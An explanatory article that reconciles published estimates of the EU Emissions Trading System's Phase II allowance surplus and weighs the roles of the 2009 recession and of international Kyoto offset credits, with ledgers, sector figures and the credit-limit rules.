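# Recession and international offset credits as causes of the EU ETS Phase II surplus

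## What was the Phase II surplus, and how is it counted?

Since 2005, the European Union has run the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a market in a limited number of permits to emit greenhouse gases. At the end of its second trading period, Phase II (2008–2012), companies and traders held close to two billion more permits than the plants in the system had needed to cover their emissions, about as many as the EU issued in a year. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) attributes this surplus mainly to the economic crisis and a large inflow of credits from emission-cutting projects outside the system. The rules for the changeover to Phase III (2013–2020) brought still more permits to market.

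The shares of the surplus due to the recession and to credits are disputed, partly because people count the surplus in different ways. Published figures for the end of Phase II range from about 1.4 to 2 billion allowances, although they all rely on the same EU registry. Similar counting problems would apply to other caps, such as a limit on the computing power that developers may use to train AI models, which would also fix a quantity in advance when nobody can forecast demand well.

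### How cap and trade works

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total pollution, issues permits up to that limit, and lets polluters trade them. A permit in the EU ETS is called an allowance and covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect. Each plant measures its emissions over the calendar year, and an accredited auditor confirms the figure, which is then called the plant's verified emissions. By 30 April of the following year, the plant must surrender, or permanently hand back, one unit for every tonne.

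Suppose two plants emit 100 tonnes each and receive 90 allowances each. The first can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne, the second only for €40. If allowances trade at €25, the first plant will cut 20 tonnes and sell its ten spare allowances to the second, which cuts nothing. Together they emit 180 tonnes, exactly the cap, and the cuts are made where they cost least. The government has chosen the quantity of emissions and left the price to the market. If demand for the plants' products then falls, and they would emit only 170 tonnes in total even without a cap, ten allowances are left over and neither plant has to cut anything. The cap is then slack, meaning it is too high to change what anyone does.

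By 2012 the EU ETS covered more than 12,000 power stations and factories in the 27 member states, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to a Commission press release that Mondo Visione published as *EU Emissions Trading System* (2013). In Phase II, each government wrote a national allocation plan with its own total, and the Commission ruled on the plans. The European cap was the sum of the national totals, roughly two billion allowances a year.

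Governments gave most of these allowances away and sold the rest. The European Commission's *Information provided on the functioning of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2012), a draft staff paper with the most detailed figures for the period, puts the free share at about 96% of the allowances in circulation up to the end of 2011. The annual number of allowances rose from 1,994 million in 2008 to 2,084 million in 2011, partly because auctions grew and partly because governments drew on reserves set aside for new plants.

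Supply rose slightly each year, as governments had planned before the crisis, and no rule reduced it when the economy shrank. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) describes the problem as a mismatch between a fixed supply, decided in better economic times, and a demand that varies with business cycles, fuel prices and other factors.

### Why unused allowances did not disappear

The EU ETS lets firms bank unused allowances, which means holding them for a later year, and firms could bank Phase II allowances into Phase III without limit. An allowance that a steelworks did not need in 2009 could therefore cover a tonne of emissions in 2015. As a result, the Phase II surplus carried over into Phase III. If unused allowances had expired at the end of 2012, the surplus would have affected only Phase II.

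At the end of Phase II, the authorities replaced every allowance that firms had neither surrendered nor cancelled with a Phase III allowance, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). This gives an exact figure for the surplus of 1,749,540,826 allowances. The Commission still starts its yearly count of allowances in circulation with that figure. The count stood at 1,023 million at the end of 2025.

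Plants could also borrow from the following year's allowances to a limited extent. They received each year's free allowances by the end of February, two months before they had to surrender allowances for the previous year's emissions. A plant that ran short for 2008 could therefore use its 2009 allowances, and some did. This allowed the system as a whole to run a small deficit in 2008, the first year of Phase II, without mass non-compliance.

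### Credits from outside the cap

Installations could also comply by surrendering international credits. These came from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that gave industrialised countries emission targets for 2008–2012 and let them meet part of those targets by paying for cuts abroad. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earns one Certified Emission Reduction (CER) for each tonne of emissions it is supposed to have avoided. Under Joint Implementation (JI), projects in countries with their own targets earn Emission Reduction Units (ERUs) in the same way. EU law let each installation surrender either kind of credit in place of allowances, tonne for tonne, up to a maximum called its credit entitlement.

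International offset credits come from outside the cap and add to the total that plants can surrender, whereas trading allowances between plants leaves that total unchanged. The full limit on emissions from European plants in Phase II was therefore the sum of the national caps plus however many credits the plants chose to use within their entitlements.

### The formula

The surplus at the end of any year is:

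**Surplus = allowances issued + international credits surrendered − verified emissions**, each added up from 1 January 2008.

It may look strange that using a credit makes the surplus larger, since the firm has handed the credit over and it is gone. The reason is that the firm has kept an allowance it would otherwise have surrendered. Take a market with a cap of 100:

| | Allowances issued | Emissions | Credits surrendered | Allowances surrendered | Allowances left over |
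|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credits | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ten credits | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Ten credits and lower emissions | 100 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

Plants must surrender one unit, either an allowance or a credit, for each tonne they emit. If they emit E tonnes and cover C of them with credits, they surrender E − C allowances. If A allowances were issued, the surplus is A − (E − C), or A + C − E. Using ten more credits adds ten to the surplus, and so does emitting ten fewer tonnes. The formula shows how large each term was, but not what it would have been without the recession or the credits, so it cannot settle which was to blame.

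The official surplus figures count credits only when a plant surrenders them, so a CER in a company's account at the end of 2011 is not part of the surplus, even though the company may well use it in 2012. The formula also counts only emissions that auditors have confirmed. This is narrower than market demand, because banks bought allowances to resell and power companies bought them years ahead. A surplus allowance is therefore one that no plant has yet needed for compliance, though there may still be strong demand for it.

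EU legislators later wrote nearly the same formula into law because they needed an official number to trigger a reserve that takes allowances out of future auctions when the surplus is too large. The number's legal name is the total number of allowances in circulation. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2019* (2020) sets out the version of the formula then in force, which also subtracts cancelled allowances and those in the reserve, and leaves out aviation. Leaving out aviation makes a considerable difference to the Phase II figure, while the cancellations and the reserve make little.

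### The ledger to the end of 2011

The European Commission published the first full official account of the surplus in *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012). From 2008 to 2011, governments put 8,171 million allowances into circulation and plants used 549 million credits, for a total of 8,720 million units. Verified emissions were 7,765 million tonnes, which leaves a surplus of 955 million. The surplus is 406 million if only allowances are counted.

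The yearly figures below combine that report with the staff paper. All are in millions and cover the EU without Norway. Some columns are off by one because of rounding. The last row adds up the row above it.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances issued | 1,994 | 2,024 | 2,070 | 2,084 | 8,171 |
| Credits surrendered | 82 | 81 | 134 | 252 | 549 |
| Verified emissions | 2,100 | 1,860 | 1,919 | 1,886 | 7,765 |
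| Change in the surplus during the year | −24 | 244 | 285 | 450 | 955 |
| Surplus at the end of the year | −24 | 220 | 505 | 955 | |

The published report mislabels the row with −24, 244, 285 and 450 as "Cumulative surplus of allowances". These figures are annual changes, which add up to a cumulative surplus of 955 million at the end of 2011. The staff paper prints the same four numbers under the correct label, "Annual change of surplus allowances", so the error seems to have arisen between the draft and the final version. A reader who relies on the published label will conclude that the surplus at the end of 2011 was 450 million, less than half the true figure.

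The table shows a market that was slightly short in 2008 and oversupplied in every year after that. The swing to surplus in 2009 came almost entirely from emissions, which fell by 240 million tonnes while credit use stayed flat. In 2011 the surplus grew by 165 million more than it had in 2010, and 118 million of that difference came from extra credits. The rest came from a 33 million tonne fall in emissions and the 14 million additional allowances that governments issued.

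The staff paper also has a version that includes Norway, which took part in the system without being an EU member. It gives 8,783 million units against 7,843 million tonnes, which leaves a surplus of 940 million. Adding Norway lowers the surplus by 15 million because Norwegian plants were slightly short of allowances. The difference is too small to affect any argument, but it explains why two figures for the same date appear in the literature.

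### The last year of Phase II

Commission officials expected the surplus to keep growing. The staff paper estimated that it would reach 1.4 billion by the end of Phase II if 2012 repeated 2011, and gave reasons to expect more. The Commission's November 2012 market report forecast a surplus of "well over 1.5 billion", and possibly as much as 2 billion, at the start of Phase III.

The outcome was near the top of that range. The July 2013 newsletter of CDC Climat Research, a research department in the French public financial group Caisse des Dépôts, gives the best public account of all five years. Governments issued 9,996 million allowances for free and auctioned another 407 million. Plants surrendered 1,048 million credits (670 million CERs and 378 million ERUs) to cover part of their verified emissions of 9,709 million tonnes.

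9,996 + 407 + 1,048 − 9,709 = 1,742 million.

CDC Climat reached the same result by a different method, subtracting the 8,662 million allowances that plants surrendered from the number issued. The two methods have to agree when plants surrender one unit for each tonne they emit, as nearly all of them did. Both results are also within eight million of the 1,749.5 million allowances that the authorities carried over into Phase III. That difference is very small for a five-year account of some ten billion units, which is good reason to trust the figure.

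On this count, the surplus grew by 766 million in 2012, after growing by 472 million in 2011. Plants surrendered 493 million credits for 2012, nearly twice as many as the year before, in part because the EU was about to ban some types. Without any credits, the five-year surplus would be 694 million, within the 550 to 900 million that the Commission had forecast in 2010 for this part of the surplus by the end of 2012.

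### Extra supply from the change of period

In May 2013 the Commission announced a surplus of "almost two billion" allowances at the end of 2012, double the level of a year earlier. That is well above 1,742 million because it includes allowances that reached the market through the transition between trading periods. In its 2012 market report, the Commission had warned of three sources of such allowances and expected them to supply some 500 million by the end of 2013.

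One was what remained of the national new entrant reserves. Governments had held back allowances for plants that might open during Phase II, and when fewer opened than planned, they could sell the rest. The staff paper forecast that over 100 million would reach the market this way, though the amount was uncertain because several governments had yet to decide. These were ordinary Phase II allowances, so the ledger above already includes any that governments sold or gave out before the period closed, and adding them again would count them twice.

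The second source was the NER300, a fund for carbon capture and storage and for new kinds of renewable energy. It was named after the 300 million allowances from the Phase III new entrants' reserve that paid for it. In December 2011 the Commission gave the allowances to the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, to sell. The bank sold 200 million in 2011 and 2012 and the other 100 million in 2013 and 2014. The buyers in 2011 and 2012 therefore held Phase III allowances before Phase III began.

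Early auctions were the third, and the EU held them to relieve a shortage. Power companies sell much of their electricity one to three years ahead and like to hedge by buying the matching allowances at the time of the sale, so that a later rise in the carbon price cannot reduce their profit. Hedging made little difference while they received allowances for free, but from 2013 most of them would have to buy every allowance they used.

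The European Commission's staff paper gives the example of a power producer that emits 100 tonnes a year and receives 99 free allowances a year until 2012, then none. It sells a quarter of its power two years ahead and another quarter one year ahead. The producer has to buy one allowance a year up to 2010, 26 in 2011 and 51 in 2012, although its emissions have not changed. The staff paper estimates that demand of this kind would reach well into the hundreds of millions of allowances across the sector by the end of 2012.

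In July 2011, with the allowance price at about €15 and growth forecasts still decent, many analysts feared a price spike. The EU therefore agreed to auction 120 million Phase III allowances in 2012. By the time the auctions began that October, the economy had stagnated and there was no shortage of allowances. The auctions sold about 90 million between October and December, according to monthly figures in CDC Climat's June 2013 newsletter (archived by its successor, I4CE).

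Adding the pieces together gives:

- 1,750 million Phase II allowances carried over
- 200 million Phase III allowances sold for the NER300 by the end of 2012
- 90 million Phase III allowances from early auctions

The sum is 2,040 million, slightly more than "almost two billion" and consistent with the "around 2 billion" in the 2014 impact assessment. The press release of May 2013 lists the components without giving a number for each, so the difference of a few tens of millions cannot be explained with certainty. A year later, in another release carried by Mondo Visione, the Commission reported that the surplus had passed 2.1 billion in 2013.

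These 290 million allowances differ from the rest because they came from within the Phase III cap. The EU subtracted the early auctions from the 2013 and 2014 auction volumes, 60 million from each year, and the NER300 allowances left a smaller reserve for new plants. The 290 million therefore loosened the market at the end of 2012 and tightened it in the years that followed. By contrast, governments could have cancelled the allowances in the leftover reserves, which would have kept them out of the market permanently.

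### Where the figure of 1,425 million comes from

CDC Climat's June 2013 newsletter put the excess for Phase II compliance at 1,425 million tonnes, "including the use of 1,059 million international credits". Its July newsletter put the excess at 1,742 million. The totals differ by 317 million because they cover different things. The July newsletter describes its figure as excluding aviation and including auctions, which suggests that the June figure differs on both points.

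The June newsletter's figure for verified emissions in 2012, 1,950 million tonnes, includes airlines, which joined the EU ETS that year with allowances of their own. The Commission's press release gives 1,867 million tonnes for power stations and factories (misprinted as "billion") and almost 84 million for airlines, which add up to 1,951 million. The credits also match, with 1,047 million from installations and 11 million from airlines making 1,058 million, within rounding of CDC Climat's 1,059 million.

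The June figure is lower than the July total because of auctions. Subtracting the 407 million auctioned allowances from the July total leaves 1,335 million, which is 90 million below the June figure. Aviation can probably explain that difference. The staff paper gives the airlines' cap for 2012 as 212.9 million allowances, 85% of them free, or about 181 million. Those numbers were based on counting every flight into or out of the EU. The EU then let airlines limit their 2012 obligation to flights within Europe, and airlines that did so had until 27 May 2013 to return the free allowances for their other flights. A count from that spring could easily include many more aviation allowances than aviation emissions. If it included 163 million of them, the airlines would add 163 + 11 − 84 = 90 million, and the two newsletters' figures would match.

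This is a reconstruction, since CDC Climat published the June total without showing how it was calculated. The missing component could in principle be the early auctions of 2012, which also happened to total 90 million, but it would be very odd to count those Phase III auctions and leave out the Phase II ones.

| Surplus (millions) | Date | Source | Aviation | Phase II auctions | Phase III allowances sold early |
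|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 955 | End of 2011 | European Commission, EU only | Not yet in the system | Yes | No |
| 940 | End of 2011 | European Commission, with Norway | Not yet in the system | Yes | No |
| 1,425 | End of 2012 | CDC Climat, June 2013 | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| 1,742 | End of 2012 | CDC Climat, July 2013 | No | Yes | No |
| 1,749.5 | End of 2012 | European Commission, allowances carried over | No | Yes | No |
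| Almost 2,000 | End of 2012 | European Commission, May 2013 | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

The figure of 1,425 million is the weakest of these because it leaves out auctioned allowances, which plants could surrender just as they could free ones. The choice between 1.75 and 2 billion depends on the question. The larger number is the right one for how many allowances were available to buyers in January 2013, since an allowance sold early for the NER300 could be used like any other. The 1,742 million is the better starting point for dividing the surplus between the recession and the credits, because it covers the same plants on both sides of the account and leaves out the 290 million allowances that the EU had only brought forward from Phase III.

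## How far did the recession cut the demand for allowances?

Plants in the EU ETS emitted 9,709 million tonnes during Phase II. Working out how far the recession reduced that figure requires an estimate of what they would have emitted without it, and these estimates differ a lot. Forecasts from before the recession are the natural starting point, because governments and the Commission had only those when they set the cap.

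### How tight the cap looked in advance

When governments drew up their plans for Phase II in 2006, the caps they proposed looked too loose. In *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) compared the total proposed cap with 24 emissions scenarios, which combined four sets of fuel prices, three rates of economic growth and two models of industry. The proposed cap was 2,178 million allowances a year, against a central forecast of 2,352 million tonnes if carbon had no price. But in a fifth of the scenarios, emissions stayed under the cap even with no carbon price. If offset credits added 200 million a year to supply, it exceeded demand in four-fifths of the scenarios.

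The Commission then cut the national totals by an average of 10.4%, according to Kettner, Kletzan-Slamanig and Köppl (2013), in *The EU Emission Trading Scheme*. It cut every plan except the Danish, French, Slovenian and British ones. Governments issued an average of 2,081 million allowances a year, for a system that by then also covered Bulgaria and Romania. Neuhoff and colleagues had forecast emissions of 2,277 to 2,444 million tonnes without a carbon price, changing one assumption at a time, so the final cap was below all of these forecasts.

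In slides published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2008), the economist Michael Grubb estimated that the cap was about 200 million tonnes a year below business as usual, meaning what plants would emit if they were not required to cut. That implied about 1,000 million tonnes of cuts over five years, and Grubb expected allowance prices of around €20–25.

The caps assumed that the economy would grow by 2.2% a year, as Kettner and colleagues report, but the EU's GDP fell by 4% in 2009. Even the slowest growth that Neuhoff and colleagues considered was only 0.75 percentage points a year below their central case, which lowered projected emissions by about 3%.

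The forecasts were also too high for reasons unrelated to the economy. Neuhoff and colleagues acknowledged that their power model overstated current emissions by about 125 million tonnes a year, mostly because it left out contracts that made power companies pay for gas whether or not they burned it. They added that models had often predicted growth in emissions that never happened. Some of the gap between forecast and actual emissions would therefore have appeared even without the recession.

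### The fall in emissions

In *Losing the lead*, a report for the campaign group Sandbag, Morris (2012) compared emissions with a 2008 Deutsche Bank forecast. The table below uses that forecast and adds the verified figure for 2012. All numbers are in millions of tonnes.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2008 | 2,210 | 2,205 | 2,199 | 2,193 | 2,185 |
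| Verified emissions, with Norway | 2,118 | 1,877 | 1,932 | 1,895 | 1,867 |
| Gap | 92 | 328 | 267 | 298 | 318 |

Whether or not Norway is included, emissions dropped sharply in 2009, recovered slightly and then fell again. Over the five years, they were 1,303 million tonnes below the forecast. Had the forecast been right, emissions would have exceeded the allowances governments issued by about 590 million tonnes.

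In 2009 emissions fell by more than 11% in the sectors the EU ETS covers and by only around 4% in the rest of the economy. The European Commission suggests that the crisis hit some sectors harder than others. Most emissions outside the system come from transport, heating and farming. In a recession people still heat their homes and drive to work, but they put off buying cars and companies put off building, so demand for steel and cement drops steeply. Kettner and colleagues report that value added in construction fell by 9% in 2009 and production of cement and lime by 15%.

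Their figures for the largest sectors, again in millions, show how differently emissions and free allowances moved:

| | Emissions 2008 | Emissions 2009 | Emissions 2011 | Free allowances 2008 | Free allowances 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | 1,218 | 1,104 | 1,068 | 953 | 945 |
| Iron and steel | 157 | 111 | 131 | 200 | 201 |
| Cement and lime | 179 | 144 | 144 | 197 | 202 |
| Refineries | 141 | 134 | 129 | 144 | 148 |
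| Pulp and paper | 32 | 29 | 29 | 40 | 42 |

Steel emissions fell by 29% in 2009, cement emissions by 20%, and power emissions by 9%. Power still accounted for half of the total fall because the sector is so large. The number of free allowances hardly changed, because governments had fixed each plant's allocation before the crisis. A steelworks that shut a furnace in 2009 received as many allowances as it would have with the furnace running.

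To separate output from other causes, Kettner and colleagues treated a sector's emissions as the product of output, energy used per unit of output, and CO2 per unit of energy, then calculated how much each had contributed to the change in emissions since 2005. They did this for power, paper and cement, although for cement they used only output and CO2 per tonne produced. They concluded that lower output caused almost all of the fall in emissions in 2009.

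Over the longer period, emissions also fell for reasons other than the recession. Power emissions in 2008 were already 5% below their 2005 level, mainly because the sector was burning less coal and using more renewable energy. Electricity output recovered strongly in 2010, but power emissions rose only a little. Cement makers also emitted less per tonne of cement, probably because they imported more clinker, the half-finished material whose production causes most of the emissions. Importing clinker lowers demand for allowances in Europe by moving the emissions elsewhere.

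Demand for allowances did not recover when economic growth returned. In 2011 the European economy grew by 1.5% while emissions fell by 2%, which the EU's climate commissioner took as a sign that the system was working. Morris argued instead that an average allowance price of €12.10 was too low to make power companies switch from coal to gas, and that warm weather, new renewable energy and plant closures were more likely causes of the fall in emissions.

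### Where the unused allowances gathered

Almost all of the spare free allowances went to industry, while power companies ran short. Governments partly intended this. In Britain, according to the National Audit Office (2012), the government gave every sector except power enough allowances to cover its forecast emissions, and left power companies to make the whole required cut. Many other governments also favoured industry, because they expected power companies to have cheaper ways of cutting emissions and, unlike steelmakers, to face little competition from outside Europe. When output collapsed, industry was left with allowances meant to cover the growth that governments had expected.

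Morris puts the spare free allowances of industrial plants at 731 million for 2008–2011, and the power sector's shortfall at 613 million. Adding 274 million auctioned allowances gives a net surplus of 392 million before credits. Elsewhere, Morris gives the two figures as 797 million and 679 million. Both are 66 million higher, probably because only the lower figures adjust for waste gases. Steelworks receive the allowances for gases they pipe to nearby power stations and have to pass those allowances on.

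Steel and cement plants had 408 million spare allowances by the end of 2011. Ten companies in those two industries held 304 million spare allowances, including 123 million at ArcelorMittal. Morris presents the 304 million as 78% of the system-wide surplus of 392 million, which is somewhat misleading because the 392 million is net of the power sector's shortfall. The ten companies held about 42% of industry's spare allowances, which is still a large share.

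The imbalance kept growing in 2012. *One billion tonnes of CO2 avoided by the EU power sector* (Gloaguen and Alberola, 2013) reports surpluses of 356 million allowances for steel and 281 million for cement over the whole of Phase II. Power stations were 648 million short, and plants that produce both heat and power were short another 168 million. These figures show which sectors received more allowances than they needed, not which still held them. Morris estimates that power companies had to buy at least 167 million allowances from industry in 2008 and 2009.

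Whole countries also moved between shortfall and surplus. Kettner, Kletzan-Slamanig and Köppl (2012), in *The EU Emission Trading Scheme*, found that free allowances fell short of emissions in 15 of 26 countries in 2008, but in only five in 2009. Gloaguen and Alberola explain that Spain and Italy went from a shortfall in Phase I to a surplus in Phase II largely because their cement industries shrank and renewable energy grew. Germany went from a surplus of 1% to a shortfall of 10%. Its economy held up better than most, and it burned more coal as it closed nuclear plants.

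The recession created only part of industry's surplus. Steelmakers received 200 million allowances for 157 million tonnes of emissions in 2008, before the worst of the slump. To estimate the recession's effect, Morris assumed that industry would have kept its Phase I share of emissions, about 38%, and applied that share to Deutsche Bank's forecast. Industrial emissions in Phase II were on course to be 377 million tonnes below the resulting figure, and Morris attributed that gap to the recession. Industry would have had another 576 million spare allowances even if the forecast had come true.

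That calculation is rough because it attributes every tonne below the forecast to the recession, including real savings. The cement maker Holcim, for instance, attributes 3.5 million of its spare allowances to greater efficiency. The calculation also explains industry's surplus better than the surplus across the whole system. Under a fixed national cap, a generous allocation to a steelworks leaves fewer allowances for power stations without changing the total. Generous allocations to industry raised the total only if governments would otherwise have set a lower cap, as Morris assumes.

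### Gloaguen and Alberola's estimate

Plants needed fewer allowances for other reasons besides lower output. In a CDC Climat Research working paper, *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes*, Gloaguen and Alberola (2013) tried to quantify each cause. They used 147 observations from 21 countries between 2005 and 2011, covering about 93% of the system's emissions.

They first ran a regression to estimate how a country's emissions move with manufacturing output, the share of renewables in electricity, energy use relative to GDP, the price of gas relative to coal, and the carbon price. Each country had its own constant, so that permanent differences between countries would not distort the results. A 1% fall in manufacturing output was associated with a 0.4–0.5% fall in emissions, and a 1% rise in the renewable share (from 20% to 20.2%, for example) with a 0.12–0.17% fall. They found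 no statistically significant effect of the carbon price.

Then they built a business-as-usual baseline, mostly by extending the trends of the decade or two before 2005:

| | What happened | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output | Sudden fall in 2009 | Growth of 1.6% a year |
| Renewable share of electricity, 2011 compared with 2004 | Up 49.7% | Up 10.2% |
| Energy use relative to GDP | Falling | Falling more slowly |
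| Price of gas relative to coal | Varied | Fixed at its 2005 level |
| Carbon price | €3 to €23 | €1 |

Feeding the baseline values into the regression shows what emissions would have been under those conditions. To isolate one cause, they switched only that variable to its baseline value and left the others as they were. They did all this with two versions of the model, one using electricity consumption relative to GDP and the other total energy consumption relative to GDP. The results for 2005–2011, in millions of tonnes, were:

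| Cause of lower emissions | Electricity version | Total energy version |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 643 | 454 |
| Lower manufacturing output | 296 | 346 |
| Lower energy use relative to GDP | 136 | 235 |
| Gas and coal prices | 262 | Not included |
| Carbon price | −13 | 116 |
| Total | 1,324 | 1,151 |

They rounded this to a reduction of about 1.1 to 1.2 billion tonnes: some 500 million from renewables, 300 million from the downturn, 100–200 million from lower energy intensity and about 200 million from switching between coal and gas. The switching estimate arises because gas was unusually expensive relative to coal in 2005, the baseline year. Gas was relatively cheaper in most later years, which favoured gas-fired plants. This estimate is among the less certain ones because only one version of the model includes the effect, which is barely significant.

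If these numbers are right, the recession caused only 20–30% of the reduction. This is probably too low. Gloaguen and Alberola acknowledge that the energy intensity variables probably pick up part of the crisis, and their calculation includes the downturn only through manufacturing. They tested the energy sector's output and dropped it because they found no significant effect, although half of the fall in emissions in 2009 came from power and heat.

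The renewable share is also a problem because it rises when demand for electricity drops, even if nobody builds a new turbine. Power companies turn down their coal and gas plants first, since wind and hydro plants have no fuel costs. The model then counts the resulting fall in emissions as an effect of renewable energy.

The stated margins of error, 90 and 65 million tonnes, measure how closely the model reproduces actual emissions, not how plausible the baseline is. For Phase I the method gives a reduction of 200–220 million tonnes, while most of the studies that Gloaguen and Alberola cite found 50–120 million, so the baseline may be somewhat high. They called the paper preliminary and said they were revising it to improve the choice of variables.

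### Why the baseline matters so much

In November 2012 the European Commission called the economic crisis "clearly the major cause" of the fall in emissions since 2008. Gloaguen and Alberola, writing partly in reply, concluded that the downturn was a significant cause but not the dominant one. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting year, as Gloaguen and Alberola's annual figures show.

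Between 2008 and 2009, the reduction relative to their baseline grew by 146 million tonnes in the electricity version of the model and 162 million in the total energy version. Lower manufacturing output accounts for 128 million and 150 million of that, or around 90%. Kettner and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. From 2008 to 2011, the reduction grew by 137 million tonnes in both versions. Manufacturing accounts for 70–82 million of this and renewables for 67–99 million, so the two contributed about equally. Renewables come out well ahead only when the count starts in 2005 and so includes several years of their growth before the crisis. The Commission was therefore right about 2009, but "clearly" was too strong for the period as a whole.

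The estimate also depends on the baseline for output. Gloaguen and Alberola use a trend of 1.6% a year, which is slower than manufacturing grew from 2005 to 2008. By 2007 output was above the trend, and in the model this raised emissions by 29–34 million tonnes that year. Part of the slump that followed only brought output back to the trend, so it does not count as a reduction. Comparing 2009 with the pre-crisis peak would give a larger effect from the same data.

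Studies also differ in which effects they attribute to the recession. In *Impact of the economic recession on the European power sector's CO2 emissions*, Declercq, Delarue and D'haeseleer (2011) treated changes in electricity demand, fuel prices and the carbon price as effects of the recession. They estimated what each would have been without the crisis, then simulated the power sector in 2008 and 2009. Gloaguen and Alberola's breakdown instead treats fuel prices and the carbon price as causes separate from the downturn. The recession's effects can also work in opposite directions, since lower demand reduces emissions while a cheaper allowance raises them by making coal more attractive.

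The most useful baseline for explaining the surplus is the level of emissions people expected when they set the cap. Renewable energy lowers emissions whether or not anyone foresaw it, but it makes a cap looser than planned only if it grows faster than planned. Deutsche Bank's 2008 forecast already allowed for the EU's renewable energy policy, yet emissions from 2008 to 2011 were 985 million tonnes below it. Morris names the recession as the principal cause of the gap. Gloaguen and Alberola use a baseline that leaves out most of the growth in renewables and find a similar total for those four years, 949–1,103 million tonnes, but they attribute only 281–328 million tonnes of it to the downturn.

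The 985 million is best read as an upper limit on the recession's effect up to 2011, and the roughly 300 million as a low estimate. Part of the gap could be due to ordinary forecasting error or to renewable energy growing faster than the bank expected. Morris does not say how much renewable energy the bank expected before 2012.

A later study supports a figure well above 300 million. Chèze, Chevallier, Alberola and colleagues followed 1,453 power plants from 2005 to 2012 and found that the recession was the main cause of lower emissions in Phase II. They looked only at power plants, where renewable energy has its most direct effect and where the 2013 paper had found that the sector's own output played no significant role.

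## How did a billion international credits enter the market?

While the recession lowered the number of units that plants had to surrender, a growing share of those units came from outside the cap. Plants and airlines surrendered 1,059 million international credits for their emissions from 2008 to 2012. About 675 million were CERs from projects in developing countries, and 383 million were ERUs, mostly from Russia and Ukraine. The EU's basic rules for using credits, written in 2004, did not tie their use to a shortage of allowances.

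### The Linking Directive

The EU opened its carbon market to Kyoto credits in October 2004, shortly before trading began, through the Linking Directive (European Union, *Directive 2004/101/EC*, 2004). According to the directive's preamble, legislators wanted to lower the cost of meeting the EU's Kyoto target. They also expected demand for credits to draw European companies into clean technology projects abroad.

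When a plant handed in a credit, its government issued one new allowance, which the plant immediately surrendered. Legally, each credit therefore created an allowance on top of the national cap.

The directive excluded credits from nuclear power and from forestry and other land use. Hydroelectric projects above 20 megawatts had to follow international guidelines on dams. A project inside the EU that cut emissions at a plant already covered by the EU ETS could earn credits only if someone cancelled the same number of allowances, so that the same tonne was not counted twice. The directive did not restrict credits from destroying industrial gases, which later became the largest group.

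The directive set no EU-wide limit on the use of credits. Each government set a limit for its own plants, as a percentage of their free allowances. Governments had to respect the Kyoto principle of supplementarity, under which countries may use credits in addition to cutting emissions at home but not in place of it. The directive required only that domestic action be "a significant element" of the effort.

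### How governments set the limits

The Commission turned this principle into a formula in *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006). It compared a country's Kyoto target with its emissions in the base year, its emissions in 2004 and its emissions forecast for 2010, and took the largest gap. The country could cover half of that gap with credits. The Commission then subtracted the credits that the government planned to buy and divided the remainder by the country's yearly cap for EU ETS plants.

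For example, a country might have a Kyoto target of 92 million tonnes a year. It emitted 100 million tonnes in the base year and 104 million in 2004, and expects to emit 106 million in 2010. The largest gap between its emissions and the target is 14 million tonnes, and it may use credits for half of that, or 7 million a year. If the government buys 2 million, 5 million are left for companies. With a cap of 40 million allowances, each plant may use credits equal to 12.5% of its allocation. If the government bought 4 million, the formula would give 7.5%, but the Commission always allowed at least 10% to keep companies interested in projects in developing countries.

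The resulting limits ranged from 0% in Estonia (raised to 10% in 2011) to 20% in Germany, Spain, Norway and Latvia. *Use of Kyoto credits by European industrial installations* (Stephan, Bellassen and Alberola, 2014) puts the average at 13.6% of Phase II allocations, or about 1,400 million credits over five years (280 million a year). Airlines could use another 12.5 million in 2012.

Plants were entitled to use about 280 million tonnes of credits a year, more than the shortage that the credits were supposed to relieve. Michael Grubb estimated in 2008 that the cap would force plants to cut about 200 million tonnes a year. If he was right, plants could have covered the entire shortage with credits and still had 80 million tonnes a year of unused entitlement. The limits were this high because the formula counted the cuts needed across the whole economy, including transport and heating, but gave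 the resulting entitlement to EU ETS plants alone. The formula also used the largest of three gaps and guaranteed 10%, which loosened the limits further.

In *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus national allocation plans II*, Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) estimated that an inflow of 100 million credits a year would push supply above demand in half of all cases under the looser caps governments first proposed. Plants later used an average of 212 million credits a year, more than twice the inflow in that estimate.

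A plant's credit entitlement was a percentage of its free allowances, so the plants with the most generous allocations could also use the most credits. A steelworks with allowances to spare had a larger entitlement than a power station with the same emissions and too few allowances. In most countries the entitlement covered the five years as a whole, so a plant that used no credits in 2008 could use all of its entitlement in 2012. Only Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania set yearly limits and did not let plants move entitlement between years.

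### The 2009 revision

The EU revised these rules in April 2009 as part of the reforms for Phase III, but politicians had agreed on the changes in 2008, before anyone knew how deep the recession would be. The revised Article 11a of the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the law that created the EU ETS, let plants carry any unused entitlement forward to 2020. It also guaranteed every existing plant an entitlement of at least 11% of its Phase II allocation, which helped plants in countries with low limits. Plants that joined later could cover at least 4.5% of their Phase III emissions with credits, and airlines at least 1.5%.

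Credits could make up no more than half of the EU-wide reductions below 2005 levels over 2008–2020. Stephan and colleagues estimate that these rules together raised the total limit from about 1,400 million to about 1,650 million credits. The additional 250 million had to cover eight years, or 31 million a year, a ninth of the Phase II rate.

This was a severe restriction for Phase III, but it did not affect Phase II. Plants could still use 1,400 million credits whenever they liked. Project developers had planned for demand of around 280 million credits a year to continue. A project can take three years to deliver its first credits, and developers found it hard to pull out once they had started the UN's approval process. They also lost a possible new source of demand when the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 failed to produce a treaty.

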